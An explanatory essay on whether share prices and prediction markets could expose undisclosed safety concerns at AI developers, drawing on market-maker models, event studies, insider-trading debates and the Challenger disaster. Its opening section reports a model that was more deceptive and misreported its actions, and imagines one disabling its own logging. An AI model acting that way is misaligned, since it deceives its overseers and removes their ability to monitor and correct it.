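# Can financial and prediction markets reveal hidden safety concerns inside AI developers?

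## How a market price can reveal what insiders know

People often trade because they know something, and their trades move the market price to reflect that information. Economists call this process price discovery. Much of the information is public, such as an earnings report, but some is known only to a handful of people, whose orders can shift a price before anyone publishes what they know. If this can happen with a takeover bid, it might also happen with a safety problem inside a company that builds advanced AI.

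Suppose an engineer works at such a company, which plans to release a new model in six weeks. In the engineer's tests, the model sometimes switches off the software that logs its actions. The engineer believes it will do the same on customers' machines, and the company has told nobody outside. A real case from September 2026 began similarly. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, called off the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after testing it. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than the previous version and at times misreported what it had done. Outsiders learned of this when the Wall Street Journal broke the news on 28 September, after OpenAI had decided against the release. The engineer's case is harder because the company still plans to release the model.

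A hidden safety concern is a worry about a system's safety that people inside a developer have not shared with outsiders. It can take at least three forms. The first is a known fact. For example, an engineer may know from the logs that the model disabled its monitoring in 40 of 1,000 runs, and any colleague who read them would agree. The second is one side of a disputed judgment, where everyone has seen the same logs but people disagree about what they mean for customers. The third is a suppressed warning, where an engineer reported the problem and a manager kept the report from going any further.

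Disputed judgments seem to be common. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that many employees no longer believed the two companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. The article drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the companies. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. An employee who trades on such a view may be wrong, and a colleague with the same access may take the other side of the trade.

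Insiders can also make their concerns public. KFBK News Radio's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) summarizes an essay that David Robinson published in *The Atlantic* on leaving OpenAI after three and a half years. Once the essay was out, anyone could trade on Robinson's opinion of the company, but any confidential test results behind such an opinion would still be hidden.

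### Three things to trade

The engineer could try to profit from the concern in three places. The most familiar is the stock market, if the developer has listed its shares, as Anthropic has. A share is a claim on all of a company's future profits, so the flaw affects the share price only through its effect on those profits, for example by driving away customers, prompting lawsuits or delaying a product. To bet on a fall, the engineer can sell shares they already own or sell short, which means borrowing shares, selling them and hoping to buy them back for less.

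An event contract is much narrower. It pays a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens, and nothing otherwise. A prediction market is a market in these contracts, and people read its prices as probabilities, so a $1 contract trading at 5 cents implies a chance of about 5%. The engineer might buy "yes" on a contract that pays if the developer withdraws the model for safety reasons within three months of release. Many real contracts also depend on whether an event happens by a set date. *ForesightFlow* (Nechepurenko, 2026) reviewed the publicly documented cases of suspected insider trading on Polymarket, a large public prediction market, and found that they systematically involved contracts with such deadlines.

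The wording of a contract determines what its price can reveal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it had slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the cancelled model, because internal evaluations had found possible cybersecurity risks. Later that month, as the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reported in *OpenAI新AI模型數週內問世？* (2026), traders on Polymarket put the chance of a release by 15 September at about 59%, and by the end of September at about 72%. The end-of-September figure had been as high as 78% in July. Although these prices plainly had something to do with safety, the contracts paid out according to the release date. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, so someone who knew of a grave flaw and bet on a long delay would have lost money.

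The third place is an internal market, a prediction market open only to a company's own staff. Managers choose the questions, and players often trade with points that they can exchange for prizes. Because the traders may already see confidential material, the questions can be far more specific than those on a public market, such as whether a model will pass its final safety review at the first attempt. Managers can also offer a conditional contract, which counts only if the company makes a stated decision and otherwise refunds everyone. The price of a contract on "a severe incident within 90 days, if we release in October" reflects how dangerous traders think that release would be. Without the condition, the price would also reflect the chance that the company holds the model back.

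### How an order moves the price

In the standard models, a market maker takes the other side of the engineer's trade. A market maker is a person or program that always offers to buy and sell, and adjusts its prices in response to the orders it receives. Some of its customers are informed traders, who trade on knowledge that the price does not yet reflect. The market maker loses money to them on average and cannot tell who they are.

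Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, worked out how a market maker should set prices when some customers know more than it does. Customers arrive one at a time and anonymously, and each may buy one unit, sell one unit or leave. A purchase is slightly more likely if good news is on its way, since informed traders buy only then. The market maker therefore sets its selling price (the ask) at what it would think the asset was worth if it knew the next customer wanted to buy. It sets its buying price (the bid) in the same way, supposing that the next customer wants to sell. The ask is higher than the bid even if running the market costs nothing, because the market maker has to cover its losses to informed traders with gains from everybody else.

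The engineer's withdrawal contract shows the size of the effect. Say that the market maker starts with a 5% estimate that the developer will withdraw the model. One trader in ten is informed and knows the outcome for certain. The other nine buy or sell at random, with equal chances. If a withdrawal is coming, the next order is a purchase with probability 0.10 + 0.45 = 0.55. If none is coming, only the random traders buy, and the probability is 0.45. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then says that each purchase multiplies the odds by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22. In general, where *a* is the share of informed traders:

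new odds = old odds × (1 + *a*) / (1 − *a*)

The estimate starts at 5%, or odds of 5 to 95. One purchase would raise it to 6.0% and one sale would cut it to 4.1%, so the market maker offers to buy at 4.1 cents and sell at 6.0 cents. Each sale cancels out a purchase, so the estimate depends only on the difference between the two totals. After ten net purchases, the odds are about 7.4 times what they were and the estimate is about 28%. If all ten orders came from the engineer, with nobody else trading in between, they would cost about $1.51 in total and pay $10 if the developer withdrew the model. That potential profit gives the engineer a reason to trade, and the trades reveal the engineer's information by moving the price.

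If only one trader in a hundred is informed, each purchase multiplies the odds by only 1.02. Ten net buys then raise the estimate from 5% to about 6.0%, as much as a single purchase did when one trader in ten was informed. Reaching 28% would take about a hundred net buys, and these also build up more slowly because a smaller share of the orders comes from informed traders. If a withdrawal really is coming, reaching 28% takes about 100 trades on average when one trader in ten is informed, and about 10,000 when one in a hundred is. Glosten and Milgrom derive the general rule that, for small *a*, the number of trades needed to get nearly all the private information into the price grows roughly with 1/*a*².

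Adding informed traders does not always help, though. In a variant of Glosten and Milgrom's model, uninformed customers care about the price and stay away when the gap between bid and ask is wide. When three traders in ten are informed, there is no ask price at which the market maker breaks even, so nobody can buy. A market that shuts down completely stays shut until the insiders leave or their information gets out some other way.

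The worked example also assumes that informed traders are never wrong, which is more realistic when they know a fact than when they are making a disputed judgment. If they bet on the right side only 80% of the time, ten net buys raise the estimate to about 15% instead of 28%.

The insider in Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, has a further choice to make, namely how much to trade. A single insider knows what an asset is worth, "noise traders" buy and sell at random, and market makers see only the total of all the orders. The insider wants to trade a lot but knows that a large order gives the game away. In the simplest version, with one round of trading, the price moves in proportion to the total order:

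price change = λ × (insider's order + noise traders' orders)

Here λ (lambda) is half the uncertainty about the asset's value divided by the usual size of the noise traders' orders, both measured as standard deviations. Suppose the value of a share is uncertain by $10 and noise traders typically buy or sell a net 1,000 shares. Then λ is half a cent per share. An insider who knows the share is worth $20 less than its price does best by selling 2,000 shares. On average, that sale lowers the price by $10, halfway to the share's true value, and earns the insider $20,000.

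Two results from the model matter for early warning. First, when trading is continuous, Kyle's insider spreads the orders out, so the information enters the price at a constant rate and the last of it arrives only as trading ends. If the truth about the engineer's model were due to come out on release day, an engineer who followed this strategy would reveal it steadily over the whole six weeks. Second, if the noise traders double their orders, the insider doubles the size of the trade and the profit, and the price ends up just as informative as before. Random trading makes informed trading profitable by hiding it. In a thin market, where there is little random trading, small orders move the price and large profits are impossible.

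There is some evidence that prediction markets work as Kyle's account describes. *Price Formation in Field Prediction Markets* (Bossaerts, Yadav and colleagues, 2022) tested that account against the common explanation that these markets are accurate because they average many people's guesses. It used a market whose players started with 1,000 points and competed for about $105,000 in cash rewards over a year and a half. The researchers identified traders who behaved as Kyle's insider should, pushing the price back towards their own estimate whenever others had moved it away. These people's trades made prices better at separating events that later happened from events that did not. Everyone else's trades made prices worse at this, and larger trades did more damage. The pattern held in data from four earlier studies, in which experts bet on whether published experiments would replicate. The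 successful traders may have been skilled at using public information rather than in possession of secrets, but the results still give some support to the idea that one well-informed engineer could matter more to a price than a large crowd.

### Telling an unusual move from an ordinary one

Share prices move every day for reasons that have nothing to do with any engineer. To separate a company's own news from the general drift of the market, economists calculate an abnormal return, the part of a share's price change that the movement of the whole market does not explain. The usual formula, as MacKinlay (1997) sets it out in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, is:

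abnormal return = *R* − (α + β × *R*m)

*R* is the return on the share that day and *R*m is the return on a broad market index. The numbers α and β describe how the share normally moves with the index, and the analyst estimates them from an earlier period. If α is zero, β is 1.2 and the index falls by 1%, the share would normally fall by 1.2%. If it falls by 4% instead, the abnormal return is −4% + 1.2% = −2.8%.

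An event study tests whether abnormal returns around an event are too large to be due to chance. The analyst sets the event's date, chooses an event window around it, and uses data from before the window to estimate α, β and how much the share normally varies from day to day. The analyst then adds up the abnormal returns in the window and divides the total by its standard error, a measure of how much the total would vary by chance. Analysts conventionally treat a result above about 2 or below about −2 as statistically significant.

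MacKinlay illustrates the method with 600 quarterly earnings announcements by 30 large American companies. The 238 announcements of bad news had an average abnormal return of −0.68% on the day. The standard error was about 0.10%, so the result is nearly seven standard errors from zero. In the twenty trading days before the bad news, the shares had drifted down by an average of 0.86%, more than they lost on the day itself. A leak of information into prices would produce a drift like this, but the drift is only about two standard errors from zero if each of those days was as noisy as the announcement day.

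The precision comes from averaging over hundreds of announcements. For a single announcement, MacKinlay's figures imply an ordinary daily variation of about 1.5%, so one company's share price would have to move by roughly 3% in a day to count as unusual under the test. The −2.8% move in the example above would be too small. If a withdrawal would reduce the value of the engineer's company by a tenth, and investors raised their estimate of its probability from 5% to 28%, as in the worked example, the share price should fall by about 2.3%, which would also be too small. MacKinlay warns that tests on one event "are not likely to be useful".

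Looking for a hidden concern at one AI developer means studying one firm and one event, a problem that lawyers in securities fraud cases also face. *The Logic and Limits of Event Studies in Securities Fraud Litigation* points out that academics designed event studies for many firms or many events, and that whether a single move counts as highly unusual depends on the analyst's choices. *Valid Inference in Single-Firm, Single-Event Studies* finds that the standard test is unreliable in such cases, producing false alarms and missing real events. The paper instead proposes ranking the share's past abnormal returns and checking where the new one falls. With 100 earlier days to compare, a drop is unusual at the 5% level if it is worse than all but about the five worst. This corrects the rate of false alarms, but a small move in a volatile share is still hard to detect.

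Researchers already apply event studies to AI. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) compares the returns of shares that move strongly with an AI factor and shares that do not, around the dates on which Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI released major models. The gap in returns is wider around releases, though an important part of it builds up gradually at other times. Such a study is possible because release dates are public. With a hidden concern, the analyst learns the date only when the news comes out, and can then check whether the price moved first. An event study can therefore show afterwards that a price gave early warning of a concern, but it is a poor way to detect that warning at the time.

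### What has to hold for an early warning

For the engineer's knowledge to reach the public through a price, five things have to be true.

1. Someone knows. The flaw is real, and at least one person has seen enough of it to be right more often than the market is.
2. That person can trade. The engineer needs money, an account and the willingness to take the risk, quite apart from whether the trade is legal.
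3. There is a contract whose payoff depends on the concern. A share in a huge company may barely depend on it, and a contract on a release date may pay the wrong way.
4. The trade moves the price, and by more than the random orders of other people do.
5. Outsiders understand the move in time to act, which here means before the model reaches customers.

Each condition's probability is estimated assuming the earlier conditions hold, so the probabilities multiply. If each were 80%, the chance that all of them would hold is about one in three.

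The fifth condition is easy to overlook because the models of Glosten and Milgrom and of Kyle only cover how the price is set. When a contract climbs from 5 to 28 cents, the public sees the new price but not the reason for it. The buyer might be an engineer with the test logs or a gambler who has read a rumor. Nechepurenko notes that existing methods for identifying informed trades on prediction markets work almost entirely after the fact. One of the main methods checks which traders made a profit, and nobody can see that until the contract has paid out.

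## Four views on whether markets would expose safety problems

Economists, lawyers and forecasters have argued for decades about whether such conditions hold, mostly with corporate fraud or botched projects in mind. Some would let insiders trade, some would run the market inside the company, and others would rather protect employees who report problems. Sceptics expect markets to miss hidden safety concerns or produce prices too noisy to act on.

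### Let insiders trade

The case for insider trading draws on Hayek's (1945) essay about central planning, *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, which argued that the knowledge an economy depends on exists only as "dispersed bits" held by separate people. Much of it concerns particular circumstances, such as a machine standing idle, and never reaches a planner's statistics, but prices still convey it. If a source of tin is lost, tin becomes more expensive, and manufacturers who have never heard of the loss use less of it.

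An engineer's test logs are knowledge of this kind, but the tin example fits them only partly. Hayek thought it "very significant" that tin users need not know why tin is scarce, since they should use less of it in any case. A customer about to install an AI model does need to know why its developer's share price has fallen. If it fell because the model disables its own logging, the customer should take precautions that would be unnecessary if it fell because a competitor's model was cheaper.

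Law professor Henry Manne made the case for share prices in 1966. He argued that if insiders are allowed to profit from undisclosed information, they will trade on it, prices will absorb it faster, and capital will move sooner to its best uses, as summarized in *Insider Trading in a Mannean Marketplace* (Bullard, 2016). Manne also had lower-level employees in mind. *Henry Manne on Behavioral Finance & Insider Trading* (Truth on the Market, 2006) quotes an opinion piece that would encourage trading by people including "assembly-line workers, administrative assistants, office boys". This matters for safety problems because a junior tester may notice them long before the board does.

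Manne later credited prediction markets with a further advantage, the ability to "segregate specific causes of share-price changes" (quoted in Abramowicz and Henderson, 2007, *Prediction Markets for Corporate Governance*). Knowledge Problem's *Prediction Markets or Insider Trading Could Reveal Information Hidden from Upper Management* takes up the idea with the example of Boeing, which postponed the first deliveries of its 787 airliner by six months after the condition of the first plane surprised its top managers. People on the assembly line presumably knew more, but the example doesn't show whether they would have traded on it.

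Manne's proposal would have excluded anyone whom a contract or other legal duty barred from trading. According to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, OpenAI forbids its staff to use confidential information for personal gain, "including in prediction markets", and dismissed an employee for allegedly doing so. An engineer there could not trade even under Manne's rule. *Insider Trading and Prediction Markets*, by the economist Robin Hanson (2007), would let each firm decide whether its insiders may trade. This poses the same problem, because a firm with a flaw to hide has an obvious reason to refuse.

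Hanson also discusses a rule that would let well-informed people trade with ordinary investors if they announced each trade in advance, perhaps by an hour. His aim was to protect the investors. For a safety concern, the announcement might be more useful than the trade itself, because outsiders would learn that someone with inside knowledge was selling. The developer's managers could also use it to work out whom to question.

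By 2026, Hanson was defending insider trading on public prediction markets more bluntly. "You want them trading," he told Roytburg (2026), in *Kalshi and Polymarket are racing to ban insider trading*. He argues that these markets exist to inform decisions, and that insiders improve the prices, which makes them more useful for that purpose. He accepts that organizations may use contracts to keep their secrets, but thinks outsiders may also try to uncover them, as journalists do. If a law would stop government employees from trading, he suggests asking whether it should also stop them from talking to reporters. This comparison is weaker than it looks because a reporter can check a source's story and publish it, but the public learns only a price from an insider's trade.

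Hanson also told Roytburg that half of a share's price response to a major announcement comes before the news is public, and that insider trading causes half of that early movement. The first claim roughly fits MacKinlay's sample of bad earnings news, in which shares fell slightly more before the announcement than on the day itself. The sample can't confirm the second claim because it doesn't show who was selling.

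Shayne Coplan, Polymarket's chief executive, has made the commercial version of the case. Gizmodo quotes him telling the news site Axios that Polymarket "creates this financial incentive to divulge information to the market". He told the television program *60 Minutes* that it was good for people to have "an edge to the market". But by April 2026, Roytburg reports, both Polymarket and its competitor Kalshi had introduced rules against employees trading on contracts tied to their employers.

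Some legal scholars take a more moderate position. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Prediction Markets Need Informed Traders* (2026) argues that better-informed forecasts benefit everyone, not just the winning trader, and that existing law already bars much improper trading. Macey and Enriques, writing for the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI), would let lawfully informed traders trade but ban exchanges from listing contracts that invite corruption. They compare such contracts to life insurance on a stranger, which gives the holder a reason to want the stranger dead. A contract on whether a developer withdraws a model would best express the engineer's concern, but it might fall under that ban because a few managers decide the outcome.

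A short forum post, *How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?*, applies the argument to AI developers. It suggests that prediction markets could keep the public and policymakers aware of what is happening inside the labs, because markets combine public information and draw out what insiders know. The post cites Joe Biden's replacement as a presidential candidate in 2024 as a big political decision based on movements in prediction markets, and asks whether someone should subsidize the most important markets on AI.

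The author acknowledges several risks. Markets might leak information that is itself dangerous, and people inside the labs might behave worse if they expected leaks. Lab employees might grow richer at everyone else's expense, since they have better information and better AI to trade with. The author also doesn't know how to ensure enough trading, or how to price contracts when traders take the possibility of human extinction seriously. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by a certain date, and that in half of those cases nobody could collect or use the winnings. A contract that pays $1 if the catastrophe happens is then worth only about 5 cents to the engineer, so a price based on that value would reflect about half the risk the engineer sees.

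### Put the market inside the company

An internal market could use confidential facts without first making them public. Supporters point to how companies handle bad news. Hanson argues that the most valuable knowledge in a firm concerns what people expect and intend. Because this knowledge gives its holder an advantage, he says, managers keep it "close to the vest" and often find it easier to learn what a competitor is doing than what another division of their own firm is doing. Abramowicz and Henderson add that each layer of management filters the information it passes up, not always innocently. Employees who go over a manager's head risk their jobs.

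A market lets employees get information to the chief executive without going through their managers. An employee who thinks an official forecast is wrong can bet against it, anonymously if the company allows, and the chief executive sees the resulting price. Abramowicz and Henderson describe this as "anonymous whistleblowing". They also expect people to bet more when they are more confident, whereas a vote or staff survey does not let people weight their answers this way. In their main example, employees trade on whether the company will have to restate its accounts. A safety market could work the same way, with a contract on whether an outside audit will find that a model disables its monitoring.

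Few people may want to trade on such a narrow question. Abramowicz and Henderson's solution is a subsidized automatic market maker that uses Hanson's market scoring rule. Anyone may replace the current estimate with a new one, and the rule pays them according to how much closer they bring it to the truth. In the common logarithmic version, the payment is:

payment = *b* × ln(new estimate ÷ old estimate)

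Both estimates are for the outcome that happens, and *b* sets the size of the stakes. If *b* is $100 and the engineer raises the market's estimate of an incident from 5% to 28%, the engineer gains about $172 if the incident happens. If it doesn't, the engineer loses about $28, because the estimate of "no incident" fell from 95% to 72%. If the market starts at 5%, the company can lose at most about $300, however much people trade.

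Abramowicz and Henderson imagine subsidies of millions of dollars for the biggest decisions. With *b* at $1 million, the same trade would earn about $1.7 million or lose about $277,000, and few employees could risk that loss. Abramowicz and Henderson suggest that employees could borrow money, or sell what they know to richer outside traders. The company could more simply provide the stakes, as Hanson reports that firms do in the more serious of these markets. That also protects the company from gambling law, although people may bet more carelessly with money that isn't their own.

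The more likely the engineer's trade is to stop the release, the less profit the engineer can expect. Suppose the engineer pays 5 cents for the conditional contract on "a severe incident within 90 days, if we release in October" and thinks the true chance is 30%. If the release is certain to go ahead, the expected profit is 25 cents per contract. But if the rising price alarms the managers and leaves only a one-in-five chance of an October release, the expected profit falls to 5 cents, because the engineer only gets a refund if the release is cancelled.

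Abramowicz and Henderson notice a similar problem with accounting errors, which a company may correct once the market draws attention to them. They also describe a design that could help, although they propose it for decisions that a company is unlikely to take. An early, well-funded market pays out according to the price in a second market, which opens about a week before the decision. An engineer who pushed up the early price could then collect if the later price was also high, even if the company called off the release. But the early bet pays for predicting the opinions of other traders, who may never have seen the logs.

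They also concede that sometimes too few employees know about a problem for their trades to move the price enough for senior managers to notice, that betting against a superior's project may invite retribution, and that managers may not want a tool that exposes their mistakes. Hanson finds that frontline staff and top executives like these markets better than middle managers do, which makes sense if middle managers' influence depends on what they alone know. Company trials have had mixed results.

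An internal market could alert the chief executive to a warning that a middle manager had suppressed, but it adds little if the chief executive already knows about the flaw and wants to release the model anyway. Abramowicz and Henderson would therefore have companies publish some prices, and they suggest that regulators might one day require it. Keeping prices private also creates a problem at a developer with listed shares, because everyone who sees them may learn something that investors would want to know. Hanson warns that showing key information to all employees "could create an insider trading nightmare".

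### Protect people who report

The third camp's main objection is that a price carries little information. A board member who sees a contract's price jump still doesn't know which test failed, how often, or what would fix it. A report can include the logs, and another team can repeat the engineer's tests. The engineer can also report a problem without a suitably worded contract, money to bet, or someone to take the other side.

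If employees already know about safety problems but stay quiet for fear of losing their jobs, the remedy is to make speaking up safer. In June 2024, a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued for this in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked developers to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and not to punish employees who went public after those routes had failed. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

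Abramowicz and Henderson make the same point about illegality when they argue for markets. A manager who releases a flawed model in good faith may be breaking no law, so a statute that protects people who report crimes does little for the engineer. They also think the level of protection is hard to set, because too much may reward frivolous complaints and too little leaves people silent. They cite research finding that people outside the firm had identified more than two-thirds of corporate frauds, and that the stronger protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 American law, had not produced more whistleblowers. These are serious objections to relying on one statute about financial fraud, but they don't show that a well-designed channel for AI safety would fail.

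A company could use both reports and markets, since the better tool may depend on the kind of concern. When an engineer knows a fact from the logs, a report is clearly better because a colleague can check it. When ten engineers have read the same logs and disagree about what will happen on customers' machines, a report from one of them gives only one opinion, while a market could show how the whole group weighs the risk.

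### Expect silence or noise

Sceptics base their case on what people trade. An essay in the magazine Asterisk (2026) reports discouraging figures, although its writer is optimistic about prediction markets in general. The essayist built Google's current internal prediction market and later became chief technology officer of the forecasting site Metaculus. About 90% of the money traded on Kalshi goes on sports, and more than 80% of Polymarket's goes on sports, cryptocurrency prices or elections. The essayist excluded categories that never seemed useful, sorted the rest, and found 6,797 potentially useful markets among roughly 194,000.

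Gamblers do not by themselves make a price inaccurate, and the insider in Kyle's model needs them to profit. But gamblers on these platforms mostly bet on other things, such as football, and those bets give the engineer nobody to trade against on a contract about a model's withdrawal.

The essayist found that public markets provide "useful monitoring of risks, but not detection of them". The 2,821 markets on risks such as wars and bank failures had attracted $3.8 billion in trading, and journalists increasingly cite their prices. But a story has to be big before enough people will trade on it, and the essayist had not seen news organizations report a story whose source was a prediction market. Until someone reveals a hidden safety concern, few outsiders have a reason to open a market on it or trade in one.

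Markets also have trouble with rare events. In late 2021, Kalshi offered a contract on whether Germany's COVID cases would exceed 35,000 in the last week of December. A week before the Omicron variant hit, the price implied a 3% chance, but the contract paid out. One such miss proves little, since events with a 3% chance should happen about three times in a hundred, but the essayist reports several big misses in this series. The markets averaged only $8,000 in trading each. They also tested epidemic forecasting, where nobody knew the answer in advance, so they are weaker evidence about whether a price would reveal what an insider already knew.

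The essayist found a few dozen markets on AI itself, with $25 million in trading, and most of the questions were of little use for making decisions. Kalshi's weekly contracts on the best AI, for example, relied on Arena, a ranking based on users' votes. A trader who knew that a model was dangerous could lose money by betting against it, because the model could still be popular with users.

More trading may not be enough to solve these problems. In the essayist's data, markets with more trading were more accurate if they lasted at least 90 days, but shorter ones showed no statistically significant relationship. Accuracy also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act. Metaculus has published thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than ten years (events it rates at 70% happen about 70% of the time), but the essayist sees little effect on institutions. The essayist suggests that people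 may come to prefer AI chatbots, which can explain their forecasts. That would help with public questions, but a chatbot without access to the engineer's logs can't reveal what is in them.

### Where the views part

The views differ partly on timing. Hanson and Manne expect a price to move before any announcement. But the engineer needs a warning before release day, and Kyle's insider would still be feeding information into the price at that deadline. An internal market or a report could reach the people who control the release sooner, if they want to know. The sceptics doubt that a public market would exist in time.

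The views also differ on whether the price would depend on the safety concern. Manne's original argument applies only if the flaw affects the value of the whole company. Abramowicz and Henderson consider share prices too broad a measure and prefer prediction-market contracts on specific questions, but somebody has to think of the right question before the problem is known. If the company writes the questions, it can leave out the awkward ones.

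Whether insiders would trade depends partly on how much they could earn and how much they fear losing their jobs. Hanson needs only a few people with relevant information to take part. Yet the engineer in the earlier example would earn at most about $8.50 from ten contracts, which is hardly worth risking a job for. A large subsidy or real anonymity would change that calculation.

A developer that expects to earn billions from a release might also pay to keep the price of a "withdrawal" contract low. Abramowicz and Henderson reply that better-informed traders can easily profit from a manipulator's trades, and they cite a laboratory experiment in which attempts at manipulation generally made prices more accurate. This works only if better-informed people are free to trade, which depends on the law and on employment contracts. Manne and Hanson would loosen the legal rules, but the platforms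 are tightening their own.

The hardest question may be how trading affects reporting. Abramowicz and Henderson argue that a bet can reveal a concern an employee would otherwise have kept quiet. But an engineer who plans to bet on a flaw has a reason not to report it until after buying, because a report to the safety team could move the price first or lead the company to fix the flaw. After the purchase, the engineer profits if the model fails badly enough for the company to withdraw it. Abramowicz and Henderson consider a related danger, that an employee who bets a project will be late might then delay it. They would keep subsidies small enough that employees earn more by doing their jobs well. Small subsidies, however, conflict with the need for rewards large enough to persuade a frightened employee to trade.

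## Share prices before and after accidents

Engineers in older industries have also known about dangers that their employers had not disclosed. Several of those employers were publicly traded, so their share prices offer a rough test of whether trading can reveal such dangers. In a much-cited example, traders appeared to identify the company at fault within about an hour of the space shuttle Challenger's explosion on 28 January 1986. Some of that company's staff had known of a problem with the faulty part for at least a year.

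### The day of the Challenger explosion

The shuttle exploded at 11:39 a.m., and the Dow Jones news wire carried the story eight minutes later. The main contractors were four listed companies. Rockwell International built the shuttle and its main engines, Lockheed managed ground support, Martin Marietta made the external fuel tank, and Morton Thiokol made the solid-fuel booster rockets. The public did not know which of them, if any, was to blame. After more than four months of investigation, a presidential commission concluded that the O-rings, the seals in Thiokol's boosters, had lost their resilience in the cold and let hot gas escape.

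Traders reacted much faster. Maloney and Mulherin (2003) report in *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market* that Thiokol's shares had fallen 11.86% by the close, compared with 2.14% for Lockheed, 2.48% for Rockwell and 3.25% for Martin Marietta. Over the previous three months, Thiokol's daily return had averaged 0.21%, with a standard deviation of 1.86%. Its return that day was therefore 6.49 standard deviations below the average, while none of the other three falls reached two standard deviations. About 1.74 million Thiokol shares were traded, compared with 100,000 on a normal day.

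At first, all four contractors' shares fell. By noon Lockheed and Rockwell had each lost 5 to 6%, and a few minutes later Martin Marietta was down 8.5%. Thiokol had no noon price because the New York Stock Exchange had halted trading in its shares at 11:52, when sell orders far exceeded buy orders. The halt resembled the shutdown in Glosten and Milgrom's model, where a market maker facing too many informed customers cannot quote any price without expecting to lose money. Thiokol's shares resumed trading at $35, about 6% below their price before the explosion. They kept falling all afternoon, while the other three companies' shares recovered much of their losses.

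About half of Thiokol's fall therefore happened while its main market was closed. In the 13 minutes before the halt, investors traded only about 52,500 of its shares. Even if well-informed people made all of those sales, they avoided losses of only $113,575 in total. Someone who bought the other three companies' shares on the way down and sold them at the close would have made about 0.5%, less than the 1.1% rise in the Dow Jones index that day. Maloney and Mulherin could not identify who brought the information to the market. After a public disaster, perhaps nobody has to place a large bet, since a price can fall just because informed people refuse to buy.

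Thiokol lost about $200 million in market value that day, close to Maloney and Mulherin's later estimate of what the disaster cost it. They count $7 million in settlements with the astronauts' families, $10 million forfeited to NASA, $40 million in lost profit on $409 million of repair work, and $150 million in lost profit on a $1.5 billion contract for which Thiokol later decided not to bid. The match depends on two assumptions. The first is a 10% profit rate on the repair work and the contract; at 5%, the total would be about $112 million. The second is that Thiokol would have won the contract.

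### Inside knowledge or a good guess?

The economist John Quiggin, blogging as John Q (2005), suggested in *Crowds and market caps* that Thiokol's shares might have fallen furthest simply because the company had the most to lose from a long pause in shuttle flights. He had reread James Surowiecki's *The Wisdom of Crowds*, which presents the case as a success for collective judgment. Quiggin had often heard of the other three contractors but never of Thiokol, and assumed it was a specialist rocket maker. Surowiecki replied in the comments that Thiokol was a small conglomerate that also made salt, chemicals and airbags, and that Wall Street analysts had thought at the time that the market was overreacting.

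Maloney and Mulherin address the point with sales figures. NASA accounted for 18.23% of Thiokol's sales, against 8.53% of Lockheed's, 10.95% of Martin Marietta's and 11.86% of Rockwell's. If investors had been worried only about lost shuttle revenue, Thiokol's shares should have fallen by a little under twice as much as the others', or about 4.5%. Lost revenue could explain the whole fall only if NASA work made up nearly half of Thiokol's value. Rockets may have been more profitable than salt, so NASA's share of Thiokol's profits may have been higher than its share of sales, but half is far more than 18%. Dependence on NASA probably explains some of the fall, but not most of it.

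The boosters were also an obvious suspect. One commenter on Quiggin's post argued that anyone who sees a big, fiery explosion will blame the biggest, most fiery parts. The market's reaction to the loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003 gives this objection some support. Shares in Thiokol's new owner, Alliant Techsystems, fell by about 11.7%, almost exactly as much as Thiokol's had in 1986. But the fault lay with foam insulation on the external fuel tank. Lockheed Martin made the tank, and its shares fell by only about 3%. Surowiecki accepted that the market had got Columbia completely wrong, and thought traders had relied on their memory of Challenger.

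The booster maker's shares fell about 12% after both Challenger and Columbia, but it was to blame only for Challenger. The size of the 1986 fall is therefore weak evidence that traders had learned about the O-rings. Columbia doesn't prove that traders were guessing in 1986, though, because they had no earlier shuttle disaster to copy. Maloney and Mulherin also point to earlier research on airline crashes in which share prices seemed to reflect who was at fault.

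It is also unclear how they would have learned about them so quickly. Another commenter on John Q's post relayed a computer worker's recollection that experts on online bulletin boards were naming the O-rings as the likely cause within about 20 minutes. A third commenter searched the surviving posts from those days on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, and found none connecting the O-rings or Thiokol with Challenger.

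### The months before the launch

For early warning, the share price before the accident at 11:39 a.m. matters more than the price afterward. NASA had raised concerns about the O-ring seals as early as 1982. In July 1985, a NASA analyst warned about them, especially for cold-weather launches. Three months before the disaster, Thiokol appealed for help with the seals at a meeting of automotive engineers. On the morning of the launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended a delay because of the weather.

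Maloney and Mulherin looked for signs of this knowledge in the trading and found none. On the days of earlier launches, Thiokol's share price, trading volume and short interest (the number of shares sold short and not yet bought back) had been normal. Nobody sold Thiokol shares short on the morning of the disaster before the launch, and the price had risen slightly since the market opened. Databases of insider trades show no sales that day. The nearest sale was almost four weeks later, when a divisional officer sold 5,000 shares.

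The lack of reported sales is weak evidence because the law did not require the people who knew most, engineers and junior managers, to report their trades. Some of them may have sold shares, but any such sales were too small to affect the price.

A simple calculation suggests why so few people would have bothered to trade:

expected fall = chance of an accident × fall in the share price if it happens

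According to a commenter on John Q's post, the physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission, found that engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100, while top managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If a disaster would cost Thiokol 12% of its value, the engineers' estimate implies an expected fall of 0.12% for one launch. Thiokol's shares moved about 15 times as much on a typical day. Over ten launches, the expected fall is only about 1.1%. An engineer who thought the cold had raised the risk to one in four would have expected a fall of 3%, but also a three in four chance that the launch would go well and a bet against the shares would earn nothing.

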